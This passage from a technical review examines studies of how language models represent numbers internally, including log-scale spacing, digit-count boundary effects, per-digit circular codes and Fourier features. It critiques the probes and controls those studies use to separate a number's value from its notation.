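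Cacioli also put digit count and log value into one regression. He reports a partial R² of 55 to 63 percent for log value and 8 to 15 percent for digit count. A predictor's partial R² is the share it explains of the variation that the other predictor leaves unexplained. The two percentages are therefore shares of different amounts, not parts of one total. Suppose log value alone explains 86 percent of the variation, and the partial values are 60 percent for log value and 11 percent for digit count. Digit count alone would then explain about 69 percent, and the two together 87.5 percent. Log value would add 19 points to what digit count explains, and digit count would add 1.5 points to what log value explains. Either predictor could account for the remaining 67 points.

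### A line with bends

Cacioli did not fit a piecewise-linear scale, which is closer to log value than digit count is. On such a scale, numbers are spaced evenly from 1 to 10, evenly but more tightly from 10 to 100, and more tightly again from 100 to 1000. When fitted to log₁₀ x across the 26 numbers, this scale accounts for 99 percent of the variation, and each segment is about a tenth as steep as the one before. Distances along it match log distances with an R² of at least 0.96, so hidden states arranged this way would have passed the same tests as a logarithmic scale.

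Cacioli acknowledges that his method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions. He says he left out piecewise-linear models because efficient coding gives no reason to expect them. Place-value notation does give a reason, and in 2009 researchers studying children's number lines used it to propose a bend at 10. The Weber's-law study therefore shows compressed spacing in Llama that equal steps per digit can't explain, but not whether the compression is smooth or changes with each added digit.

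Three further controls rule out other explanations. Token count did not produce the spacing in Llama, where 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens and a check on single tokens changed R² by only 0.006. A shuffling test found that the distances follow the number (a correlation of 0.93) and not the sentence around it (about zero). Cacioli also matched the numbers with 26 nouns that the model finds about equally probable. Distances between the nouns followed their meanings, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.66, and hardly followed their frequencies, at 0.04 to 0.17, so frequency alone evidently doesn't arrange every set of words in a line. This is weaker evidence about numerals, because nouns differ in many more aspects of meaning than numerals do, and those differences could hide an effect of frequency.

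For durations and distances, the log equation again fit better than the linear one at every layer. But the durations ranged from one second to one year in mixed units, and hidden states that encoded only the unit would still put seconds, minutes, hours and days in the right order. The unit could therefore be a confound here, as digit count is for numbers. In a separate check, equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar hidden states than different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened, but did not.

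### Do the answers follow Weber's law?

Weber's law is about which quantities someone can tell apart, so Cacioli also asked the models which of two quantities is larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right in 75.2 percent of cases when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5 percent, and in 89.2 percent when it was three times as large. From the models' answers, he estimated their Weber fractions, the relative difference needed to tell two quantities apart. The estimates were 0.20 for Llama (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36) and 0.18 for Qwen (0.04 to 1.53), both imprecise. People's Weber fractions are usually between 0.10 and 0.25. Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

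A Weber fraction in the human range doesn't mean that Llama compares quantities as people do. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* gives a standard model of human comparison, in which

accuracy = Φ( ln r / (√2 · w) ).

Here r is the ratio of the larger quantity to the smaller, w is the Weber fraction, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With w = 0.20, accuracy should be 57 percent at a ratio of 1.05 and above 99.9 percent at a ratio of 3. Llama did much better than this on the hardest pairs and much worse on the easiest, so its accuracy depends on the ratio far more weakly than the Weber model predicts. Errors on pairs as different as three to one probably come from misreading an expression, not from compressed spacing.

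Cacioli also reports that Mistral scored 50 percent when comparing ordinary numerals such as 47 and 83. This score more likely reflects the prompt or the scoring than a missing ability. Cacioli infers from it that Mistral can't use its magnitude representation for comparisons, but the same paper reports accuracies of 97.6 percent for Llama and 99.4 percent for Mistral on the numeral comparisons used in an intervention. In the digit-boundary study, Cacioli reports that Mistral scored at least 99.9 percent when asked which number is larger.

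The models' chance performance on durations and distances has a similar weakness as evidence. The questions mixed units, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than comparing magnitudes.

### Extra distance where numbers gain a digit

The digit-boundary study tested six models on the numbers 4 to 20, around the boundary at 10, and on 13 numbers from 70 to 130, around the boundary at 100. Cacioli borrowed the idea from research on categorical perception, in which people find two speech sounds easier to tell apart if a category boundary lies between them. He computed the rank correlation of the hidden-state distances with two predictions, log distance alone and log distance with 1 added for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary.

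The added 1 exceeds the largest log distance between two tested numbers on the same side of 10, which is ln(9/4) = 0.81, between 4 and 9. The second prediction therefore ranks every pair that crosses the boundary above every pair that doesn't. Cacioli did not fit the added 1 to the data, so a better correlation can't come from extra flexibility in the fit. The table gives the gain in correlation from adding the boundary, averaged over the layers he analysed. The invented words and the hot/cold split are controls without a digit-count boundary at the point tested.

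| Model | Extra tokens at 10 and at 100 | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at 150 | Invented words in order | Hot/cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 | 0.012 | −0.062 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0 | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 | 0.004 | −0.069 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1 | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 | 0.005 | −0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 | 0.004 | −0.027 |
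| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1 | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 | 0.007 | −0.039 |

Adding the digit-count boundary improved the fit at every layer analysed in every model. When Cacioli placed a false boundary at 15, using the numbers 11 to 19, the fit got worse in all six models. In a regression around 10, crossing the boundary explained 5 to 27 percent of the variation in distance beyond what log distance explained.

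Token count can't explain the effect in Llama, where 9, 10, 99 and 100 are all single tokens. At 10, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's gain is only about twice its gain for invented words, which have no boundary. The evidence is much stronger at 100, where the gain is nearly 20 times the gain at 150. Cacioli attributes the larger effect at 100 partly to a change in token count for all the models, but his token table shows no such change for Llama.

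The range of numbers is a better explanation for the different results at 10 and 100. The numbers 4 to 20 span a factor of five, while 70 to 130 span a factor of less than two. Over the narrower range, log distance alone correlates at most 0.14 to 0.44 with the hidden-state distances, depending on the model, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 around 10. This leaves far more variation at 100 that the boundary could explain. The low correlations also qualify the finding of compressed spacing, because a log scale describes the broad arrangement from 1 to 1000 well but poorly predicts which numbers near 100 lie close together.

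The boundary effect may come from the leading digit rather than digit count. Every number in both control sets, 11 to 19 and 130 to 170, begins with 1. Near 100, the numbers below it begin with 7, 8 or 9 and those above begin with 1, and there is a similar change at 10. Hidden states that encoded the leading digit would also produce extra distance at 10 and 100 and none at 15 or 150. A test around 200 would help separate the two explanations, because going from 199 to 200 changes every digit but not the digit count.

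Cacioli also measured the step between neighbouring numbers. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times the average of the other steps, while the corresponding ratio at 15 was close to 1. Log spacing alone would give 1.05 at 10. But a line that bends at 10 without jumping can also give a high ratio. If each step up to 10 is six times as long as each step after it, as in the earlier example of a first-grader who places 10 at 40, the ratio is 2.25. Cacioli describes a spike at 9 to 10, which favours a jump, but the ratio alone doesn't distinguish a jump from a bend.

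### Temperatures and invented words

Cacioli used temperatures to test whether a boundary in meaning has the same effect as one in notation. He placed the boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C, where the digit count stays the same, and found no extra distance across it. He concludes that a change in notation is enough to produce a boundary effect and that a verbal category is not, though he concedes that people disagree about where hot begins. The temperatures ran from −20 to 100, so they differed in digit count and some had a minus sign, which could distort the distances on both sides of 22. The logarithm is undefined for zero and negative temperatures, and Cacioli does not explain in the method section what replaced it.

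The invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", stood for positions 1 to 17. Without information about their order, the models' hidden states showed no consistent arrangement. When the prompt first listed the words in order, the distances between their hidden states followed that order (with a correlation of 0.97 in Phi), but the gain at the false boundary was at most 0.017. Order alone therefore arranged the words along a line but produced almost no boundary effect.

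Most of the models could not classify numbers as having one digit or two. Only Gemma and Qwen changed their answer near 10, Gemma exactly at 10 and Qwen one or two numbers later. The extra distance evidently doesn't depend on a model's ability to make this classification. It does go together with a difference in number comparisons, where five of the six models favoured their answer more strongly for pairs that crossed the boundary than for pairs at the same log distance that didn't.

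### More dimensions than numbers

In both studies, Cacioli trained a probe to find a direction in the hidden states, pushed the states along it, and checked whether the model's comparisons changed. The Weber's-law probe had 4,096 weights for 26 numbers, so a perfect fit was almost guaranteed. Infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well, because adding a vector perpendicular to all 26 states to the weights doesn't change the predictions. The perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the chosen direction means anything.

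Cacioli recognised the problem and required the first principal component to correlate above 0.80 with log value. But digit count correlates with log value at 0.93 across these 26 numbers, so a component that followed only digit count would have passed.

The reverse problem affects the digit-boundary study, where the probe learned to separate one-digit from two-digit numbers. To support the probe's direction, Cacioli notes that the first component correlates at 0.83 with that split. But any component that orders the numbers 4 to 20 perfectly by size also has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the split, even if the numbers lie on a line with no gap at 10. Neither check can distinguish magnitude from digit count.

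### Early and late layers

Pushing the hidden states had more effect in early layers. At layer 5 of Llama, a push along the magnitude direction changed the probability of an answer by 0.028, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. For layer 23, where the distances fit a log scale best, Cacioli gives 0.001 in a table and 0.011 in the text, with 0.009 for random directions. Only the figures in the text match the ratio of 1.22 that he reports in both places. If they are right, the late push had about 40 percent of the early effect, but only slightly more effect than a random push. In Mistral, a push along the magnitude direction had 2.85 times the effect of a random push at an early layer and 2.29 times at a late one, a small difference.

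The contrast was sharper in the digit-boundary study, which tested only Llama. The study measured how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other, a score that averaged about 8. A push along the digit-count direction changed this score by 0.62 at layer 5, 0.02 at layer 16 and 0.06 at layer 23. Random pushes changed it by less than 0.01 at every layer. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest arrangement are not the ones that do the computation.

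That may be right, but the late pushes were probably also weaker. In the digit-boundary study, the largest push is as long as the probe's weight vector. Suppose one-digit and two-digit numbers lie 1 unit apart along the direction in an early layer and 10 units apart in a late one. To predict 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the probe needs a weight vector of length 1 in the early layer and 0.1 in the late one. The early push then covers the whole gap, and the late push covers a hundredth of it. Hidden states tend to grow as each layer adds to them, so a difference of this kind is likely. A fairer test would move the state by the same fraction of the gap at each layer.

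The effect of a push also depends on which token's state is pushed. Zhu and colleagues found that in Mistral, replacing the hidden states at a number's own tokens strongly affected the sum before layer 14 but had little effect after layer 20. By then the state at the last token mattered instead, apparently because the model had already moved the information it needed. If Cacioli pushed the states at the number tokens, his pushes in late layers came after that information had moved. He supports his own reading by quoting Zhu and colleagues as saying that late layers remember values without using them. But their remark concerns only most token positions, and they suggest that late layers do use the encoded values to calculate the answer.

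### Spread around each number

In a follow-up on the same data, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), Cacioli measured how much the hidden states for one number vary across the five sentences. He expected this spread to grow with the number, as it does in the accumulator model of human number sense. If it grew in proportion, the exponent relating spread to magnitude would be 1. The measured exponent was between −0.03 and −0.05, so the spread fell by 19 to 27 percent from 1 to 1000. After he removed each sentence's average effect, the spread fell by only 3 to 6 percent. Along the first principal component, it fell much more steeply, with exponents between −0.09 and −0.21.

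Cacioli takes this to mean that models share the spacing of biological number systems but have the opposite noise. But growing variability is a prediction of the accumulator model, which has an evenly spaced scale. *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)* explains that variability is constant on a logarithmic scale. The expected exponent is therefore 0, and the results are much closer to 0 than to 1. The spread also measures how much the sentence affects the number's hidden state, rather than noise, since a model computes the same hidden state whenever it reads the same text. It was largest for the numbers that occur most often in text, with a correlation of about 0.84, which Cacioli attributes to the greater variety of contexts in which common numbers appear.

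### Number words

Cacioli also registered a test with number words, such as "forty-seven" in place of 47, but did not run it because he thought it unlikely to change the conclusions. This test would have been the most direct check on digit count, because number words have no digits.

An older study, *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law* (Rinaldi and Marelli, 2019), provides some evidence of this kind. It used word vectors for "two" to "twenty" from a small neural network trained on 2.8 billion words of English. The network treats each word as an indivisible unit, so neither digits nor spelling can affect the result. The distance between two vectors correlated at 0.76 with the difference between the numbers. That distance and a measure of how varied each vector's entries are together accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the ratio between the two numbers. The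 pattern recurred in nine languages.

Texts therefore contain enough information to arrange numbers by size without notation, but much of that information may be word frequency. The frequencies of the two words alone accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the ratio, and adding the vector measures raised this to 85 percent. Rinaldi and Marelli also did not test whether log distance describes the vectors better than plain numerical distance, so their result supports ordering by size more strongly than logarithmic spacing.

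## Do models store the quantity or the digits it is written with?

Cacioli's controls test whether hidden states track value or digit count, but a hidden state could also record the digits themselves. For 399, it would record a 3 in the hundreds place and a 9 in both the tens and ones places. This code determines the exact value but doesn't arrange numbers by size, since 399 and 400 are consecutive yet differ in every digit. Cacioli calls this digit-wise account the most significant threat to interpreting hidden states as magnitudes.

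### One circle per digit

The account comes from Levy and Geva, who first studied the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes in addition. They gave the model 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one.

Another test had Llama pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differ in one digit. A model that compared quantities should do best when the hundreds digit differs and worst when the units digit does. Instead, Llama got 8 percent of pairs wrong when the hundreds digit differed, 3 percent when the tens digit did and 6 percent when the units digit did.

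Levy and Geva then trained a separate probe for each digit. A circular probe has two sets of weights and predicts a point on a circle instead of a position on a line. For a digit t in base b, the target is

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)).

In base 10, the digits sit 36 degrees apart on a circle, with 9 next to 0. The researchers decode each digit by taking the angle of the predicted point and choosing the nearest digit. They then join the decoded digits to get the number.

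Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the base-10 probes got every digit right for 91 percent of the test numbers in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. The base-5 probes did so for 67 and 72 percent, and no other base exceeded 16 percent. The base-2000 probe, which treated the whole value as a single digit, was right less than 1 percent of the time.

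The comparison between bases is strong evidence that the notation matters. Bases 9 and 11 require about the same angular precision as base 10, and base 13 needs only three digits for most of these numbers' range where base 10 needs four, yet the probes for all three bases fail. The comparison with the whole value is less fair because neighbouring numbers in base 2000 are only 0.18 degrees apart. The probe must therefore be accurate to within 0.09 degrees, compared with 18 degrees for a decimal digit. A 5-degree error would leave a decimal digit unchanged but shift the whole value by about 28. The probe's failure therefore shows that this circle does not give the exact value, but the hidden state may still contain a rough one.

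Some of the mistakes are also consistent with a model that stores a rough magnitude. A model that represents the last digit exactly and the total only roughly might answer 823 instead of 833, because 823 is one of the two nearest numbers that also end in 3. Larger misses such as 633 and the high error rate for differences in the hundreds are harder to explain this way, and they favour the view that the model stores each digit separately.

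### Turning 375 into 325

Levy and Geva also changed single digits in Llama's hidden states. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers by repeating the number. The tens digit, 7, belongs at 252 degrees on the circle, at (−0.31, −0.95). Reversing both signs gives (0.31, 0.95), the position of 2 at 72 degrees. Reversing the hidden state along the probe's two directions should therefore add 5 to the digit, wrapping round after 9, and turn 375 into 325.

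The researchers made this change at layer 3 for every number from 0 to 999 and for each digit in turn. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15 percent of cases for the hundreds digit, 10 percent for the tens and 15 percent for the units. In about half the cases the answer was close, for example with the altered digit off by one. Edits along a linear value direction that aimed for a specific number produced that number less than 1 percent of the time.

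These rates are far above chance, which Levy and Geva put at 0.1 percent. But they got them by multiplying the reversed part of the hidden state by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, so the edited states were far from any the model normally produces. A rough magnitude code would show up as close answers, but Levy and Geva don't report the rate of close answers for the linear edit. Adding zero also requires only copying a numeral, so the model could do the task without representing the quantity.

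### Ratings that mix strings and quantities

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how similar two numbers are, from 0 to 1. They collected ratings for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 and compared them with two distances. One is the string edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. The other is based on logarithms. Apart from a tiny constant that allows for zero, it is

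d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|),

which simplifies to 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger.

The number 785 is closer to 685 as a string but much closer to 791 as a quantity. Turning 785 into 685 takes one substitution, so the edit distance is 1, and the log-based distance is 1 − 685/785 = 0.127. Turning 785 into 791 takes two substitutions, but the log-based distance is only 1 − 785/791 = 0.008.

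This log-based distance levels off as the ratio between two numbers grows. It is 0.90 between 10 and 100 and 0.99 between 10 and 1000, whereas on a true log scale the second distance is twice the first. A good fit is therefore better evidence that a model is sensitive to ratios than that it spaces numbers logarithmically over a wide range.

The researchers repeated the task with each number marked in programming notation as either an integer, int(785), or a string, str(785). The table gives the average R² across the six models. The last column is the R² of both distances together minus the R² of log-based distance alone.

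| Prompt | Both distances | Log-based alone | Edit distance alone | Added by edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No type given | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| int | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| str | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Edit distance adds about a third less when the numbers are marked as integers and nearly twice as much when they are marked as strings, but even then the log-based distance fits better. Digit count can't account for much of either result, because both numbers have three digits in 81 percent of the pairs.

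The mixture also depends on how familiar the notation is. For Llama 3.1 70B in base 10, the log-based distance alone had an R² of 0.78, and edit distance had 0.11. When the researchers wrote the numbers in base 4 and told the model so, the R² was 0.34 for log-based distance and 0.37 for edit distance.

"Similar" is ambiguous, so a model that compares the numerals is not wrong to rate 785 and 685 as similar. Marjieh and colleagues therefore also used a question with a correct answer. It asks for a compound at about 785 parts per million and offers one test tube with 685 and another with 791. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube whose number was closer as a string, 685 in this example, in 37 percent of such cases, and in 47 percent when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o's similarity ratings reflected the strings, since edit distance fitted them nearly as well as log-based distance did, but it chose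 the closer string in only 0.02 percent of cases, and in 0.41 percent with five digits.

The researchers also trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state at the end of the similarity prompt, one to predict log-based distance and the other to predict edit distance. The probe for log-based distance correlated at 0.92 with its target and 0.39 with edit distance. The probe for edit distance correlated at 0.65 with its target and 0.53 with log-based distance. The two distances correlate with each other at 0.27. If each probe had detected only its own target plus unrelated noise, the cross-correlations would be about 0.24 and 0.17, so each probe also detects part of the other's target. However, the model is about to give its rating at this point in the prompt, so the probes may be detecting the comparison it has just made rather than how it represents either number.

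### Waves shared across models

Other studies look for repeating patterns in number embeddings. Suppose one entry of a number's embedding rises and falls as the number increases, repeating every ten numbers. This wave has a period of 10, so the entry has the same value for 3, 13 and 23. A sine and a cosine with this period together place each number on a circle. A Fourier transform measures how strongly each period is present across all the entries.

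Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The distances between numbers were more alike from model to model than the distances between 1,000 other tokens. The 63 strongest wave frequencies were also the same in every model. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest set with perfect agreement, so the figure looks more striking than it is. However, they found no such agreement for other tokens.

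They then built a probe out of waves. It computes a set of features z from the hidden state and gives every candidate value r from 0 to 999 the score

score(r) = Σ zⱼ · aⱼ · sin(φⱼ + fⱼ · r).

The probe learns the amplitudes a, shifts φ and frequencies f, and predicts the candidate with the highest score. On held-out numbers in ordinary text, it recovered the exact value more than 90 percent of the time in most layers of six models. Levy and Geva's whole-value probe used a single wave with a period of 2,000, so its form partly explains its failure.

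When a number spanned several tokens, this kind of probe could also read earlier digit groups from the hidden state at the last token. It recovered the group just before the last with 99 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell close to zero for the fifth group back. Llama 3 therefore carries a long number's digit groups forward at least partly as separate pieces.

A wave probe can be accurate even if the model stores numbers on a magnitude scale. A wave with a period of 4,000 rises steadily from 0 to 999, so it orders the numbers in that range by size. The probe learns its own frequencies, so its accuracy alone does not show how much it relies on long waves like this one rather than short ones.

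### A spike in the spectrum is not enough

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of every language model they examined. The same spikes appeared in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. They appeared even in counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a collection of web text. People probably write round numbers more often than their neighbours, which is enough to make the counts repeat every ten numbers.

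Fu and colleagues then asked whether a linear probe can use these patterns to tell what remains after dividing a number by 10, which is its last digit. They proved that a spike is necessary for this but not sufficient. Their proof uses a simple arrangement. Let r be the last digit and m the rest of the number, so that 37 has r = 7 and m = 3, and place each number on a line at

r + B · m.

If B is 0.001, all numbers ending in 7 lie just above 7, so a linear probe can easily read the last digit. If B is 7, both 37 and 40 land on 28, and numbers with different last digits are mixed together along the whole line, so a linear probe can't read the last digit. In both cases, numbers ending in 7 average exactly 7 units above those ending in 0. The strength of the period-10 pattern depends only on these averages, so it is the same in both cases.

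A network can have a strong period-10 pattern even when a probe can't recover the last digit. In one experiment, researchers trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 percent for perfect classification. Probes for the last digit scored 85 percent on a transformer, the design behind most current language models. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern, but probes on it did no better than chance.

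Changing the training text had a similar effect. When Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers in one passage with those in another, the transformer's κ fell from 85 to 29 percent. When they replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only overall frequencies, κ fell to chance. The spikes remained after both changes. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce a spike, but the last digit becomes readable only if the model learns from the contexts in which particular numbers occur.

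The probes recovered remainders well for division by 2, 5 and 10 but stayed near chance for 3, 7 and 9. Divisibility by 3 is as much a property of a quantity as evenness is. But in base 10, the last digit determines the remainder for 2, 5 and 10, while the remainder for 3 depends on every digit. In models trained on addition in base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15. The periods come from the numeral system, so these waves in the embeddings mostly encode written digits, even if they look like abstract arithmetic.

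### August as an eight

A model can use such a code even when the input contains no digits. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Instead of moving around a circle of twelve months, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

In one experiment, researchers copied part of the hidden state from a question about months into an ordinary addition. In more than 60 percent of cases, the model answered with the expected sum or that sum plus 100, such as 14 or 114. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers, so the copied state did not simply contain the month. The extra 100 suggests that the copied state specifies the last two digits but not the hundreds digit, which questions about months never require.

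Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same work by the interpretability company behind it, explains how the model adds. The model has separate circles for different periods. For example, 17 sits at 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100 circle. The model adds on each circle separately. To add 6 and 8 on the period-5 circle, it treats 6 as 1 and 8 as 3, which gives 4. The period-10 circle also gives 4, because 14 wraps around.

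Feucht and colleagues traced this computation to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 percent of its neurons. Switching them off lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86 percent. The evidence for the circles is weaker. The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to set the sum by moving the hidden state around them, and they note that other parts of the hidden state may also matter.

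"August" contains no digit, so the model's 8 can't come from the characters in the question. But its representation of the month still depends on notation, because it is organised around powers of ten and their divisors, like a written numeral. The model may have learned the connection from dates in which people write August as 8.

The mechanism may also be specific to certain models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) located the directions in the hidden state that control a model's answer to an addition. The 11 directions most aligned with waves produced 84 percent of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23 percent in the newer Gemma 4 12B.

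### How several circles fix a value

A single circle is either ambiguous or imprecise. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit but can't distinguish 5 from 375. A circle of period 1000 has a different point for each number up to 999, but the points are so close together that a small error in the angle changes the answer. The table shows how three circles together can identify 375 even if each angle is known only to within 10 degrees. The period of 1000 is hypothetical, since the longest that Feucht and colleagues found was 100.

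| Period | Angle for 375 | Angle between neighbours | What the reading allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 135° | 0.36° | 348 to 402 |
| 100 | 270° | 3.6° | Last two digits 73 to 77 |
| 10 | 180° | 36° | Last digit 5 |

Only 375 satisfies all three. The long period gives the approximate size, and each shorter period narrows the choice. The circles of periods 2 and 5 could add checks on the last digit but give no information about size.

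Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, saw this division of labour in a version of GPT-2 XL they had trained further on addition. For 15 + 93, the long waves raised the scores of all numbers near 108, and the short waves raised the scores of even numbers or numbers ending in 8. The sum of the five strongest waves peaked at 108. When the researchers read off the answer the model would give at each layer, the answers between layers 20 and 30 were often within 10 of the correct sum but seldom exact.

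Smooth circles like these are hard to distinguish from Levy and Geva's separate digits. The numbers from 370 to 379 share one point on a circle for the tens digit, but spread over 32 degrees on a circle of period 100. A linear probe can still rotate the second circle so that all ten numbers fall within 16.2 degrees of the point for 7, inside the 18 degrees that decoding allows. A probe could therefore read accurate digits from a state with only smooth circles, if there were little noise.

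The 375 experiment does not separate the two codes either, because half a turn on the circle of period 100 changes 75 to 25, which also gives 325. The near misses could help tell them apart. Separate digits should produce answers such as 315 and 335, which keep the final 5, while a smooth circle should also produce answers such as 323 or 327. Levy and Geva do not report which were more common.

### Room for a magnitude code

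A model could use any of these codes and still represent magnitude, and Levy and Geva accept that several codes for a number may coexist. This is why they enlarged the reversed digit so much. A larger change should make the model rely more on the altered code.

Circles for separate digits also can't explain how well some linear probes predict value. Because 9 lies next to 0 on a circle, no linear direction puts the ten digits in order. If a hidden state contained only three such circles, the best linear probe for the numbers from 0 to 999 would have an R² of 0.63. On a log scale, a probe that had a number's length and the circle for its first digit could explain at most 72 percent of the variation that length doesn't explain. Yuchi and colleagues' probe explained at least 83 percent, so it must have used something more, either a magnitude or a non-circular code for the leading digits.

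*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) combines the two kinds of code by modeling the hidden state for a number *a* as a weighted sum of *a* and sine and cosine waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, this sum traces a helix as *a* increases.

They first looked for the line in GPT-J, an older model with a single token for every whole number up to 361. For numbers from 0 to 99, the first principal component rose roughly in a straight line. When they included numbers up to 360, the component jumped sharply at 100. A change in token count can't explain the jump, because numbers on both sides of 100 are single tokens. The jump does fit the boundary effect that Cacioli later found at 100.

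Kantamneni and Tegmark tested which parts of the formula matter by running GPT-J on a problem with the wrong number and replacing that number's hidden state with one computed by applying the formula to the right number. The table shows how much this raised the score of the correct answer at the best layer. The polynomial uses powers of a and no waves.

| Task | Actual hidden state | Line and circles | Circles only | Polynomial |
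|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 |

For addition and subtraction, the circles have more than twice the effect of the polynomial, but for division by 5 the polynomial does slightly better. The model may need different information for these tasks, since a rounded quotient depends mostly on approximate size and a sum depends on every digit. Adding the line to the circles helps only a little in any task. But the circle of period 100 already shows roughly where a number from 0 to 99 lies, so the small gain doesn't show that size is unimportant.

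The balance between the codes can also change from layer to layer. When Juan and colleagues examined multiplication in Gemma 4 12B, a probe built on long waves could estimate the product at layers where a second probe could not yet identify it exactly. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a similar order for counts in several recent models. At the earliest points tested, probes for a count's last digit often chose a neighbouring digit, as they would if the hidden state held only an approximate amount. In the second half of the network, the probes could read the last digit in 33 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model, and confused it with neighbouring digits less often. In most of these models, though, changing the digit code had no effect on the answer.

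## Which controls separate a number's value from the way it is written?

Researchers can test whether a probe relies on magnitude, digit count or separate digits by choosing numbers for which these explanations predict different results, comparing the probe with a baseline, or changing the notation. No single control rules out every explanation, so a convincing test has to combine several.

### Choosing the numbers

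The simplest control is to hold the digit count fixed, so that a probe that detects only length scores an R² of zero. This works best when the probe is fitted to numbers of many lengths as usual, then scored separately within each length. A new probe fitted only to three-digit numbers may pick out a different direction, so its success would be little evidence about the original probe.

If a probe scores well on numbers of the same length, that is evidence against digit count as the explanation, but not against a code for separate digits. Suppose the hidden state has one entry for each digit in each place, so that 347 activates the entries for 3 hundreds, 4 tens and 7 ones. A linear probe can weight each entry by what its digit contributes, here 300, 40 and 7, and recover every value exactly, although no entry depends on the size of the whole number. A linear probe on the same entries can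 also predict log value with an R² of about 0.99. Fixing the length also weakens any test of compressed spacing, because value and log value share 93 percent of their variation among three-digit numbers.

Another control is to use a set of numbers in which rank and log value disagree. Yadav (2026) recommends sets with gaps, because value, log value and rank all rise together in an evenly spaced sample. The recommendation comes from *LLMs Counting Digits, Not Storing a Number Line*, one researcher's informal write-up of tests on twelve models. In the set 110, 120, 130, 140, 800, 900, the number 140 is one rank from 800 and three ranks from 110, but on a log scale it is seven times as far from 800 as from 110. If the distances between a model's representations of these numbers followed rank, that would count against a magnitude representation. Yadav found that log value described the distances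 better than rank in Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model for several kinds of quantity, though some differences in other models were marginal.

A model that reads each number in its own prompt cannot encode the number's rank in the set, because it has no information about the other numbers. In that design, gaps mainly protect against an analysis that is sensitive only to order. Rank becomes a serious alternative explanation when the prompt lists the whole set, as Cacioli's prompts did for invented words.

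Zero-padding gives every number the same string length while the value varies. For example, 7 becomes 0007 and 4521 stays unchanged. If a probe relied on string length, its score should collapse. Yadav reports that R² fell by at most 0.04, and by about 0.015 on average. This is evidence that string length and token count don't fully explain the probe's score. But the number of leading zeros still determines how many significant digits follow, so the test can't separate magnitude from the count of significant digits. Padding can also regroup the digits. Llama 3 splits 4521 into 452 and 1, but splits 004521 into 004 and 521, so a drop in the score could come from unfamiliar tokens.

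### Baselines that use only the text

A researcher can also fit a regression that predicts a number's value from surface features alone, such as digit count, first digit, token count and frequency in text. If the regression predicts the values of new numbers as well as the probe does, the probe's score is not evidence that the model represents magnitude.

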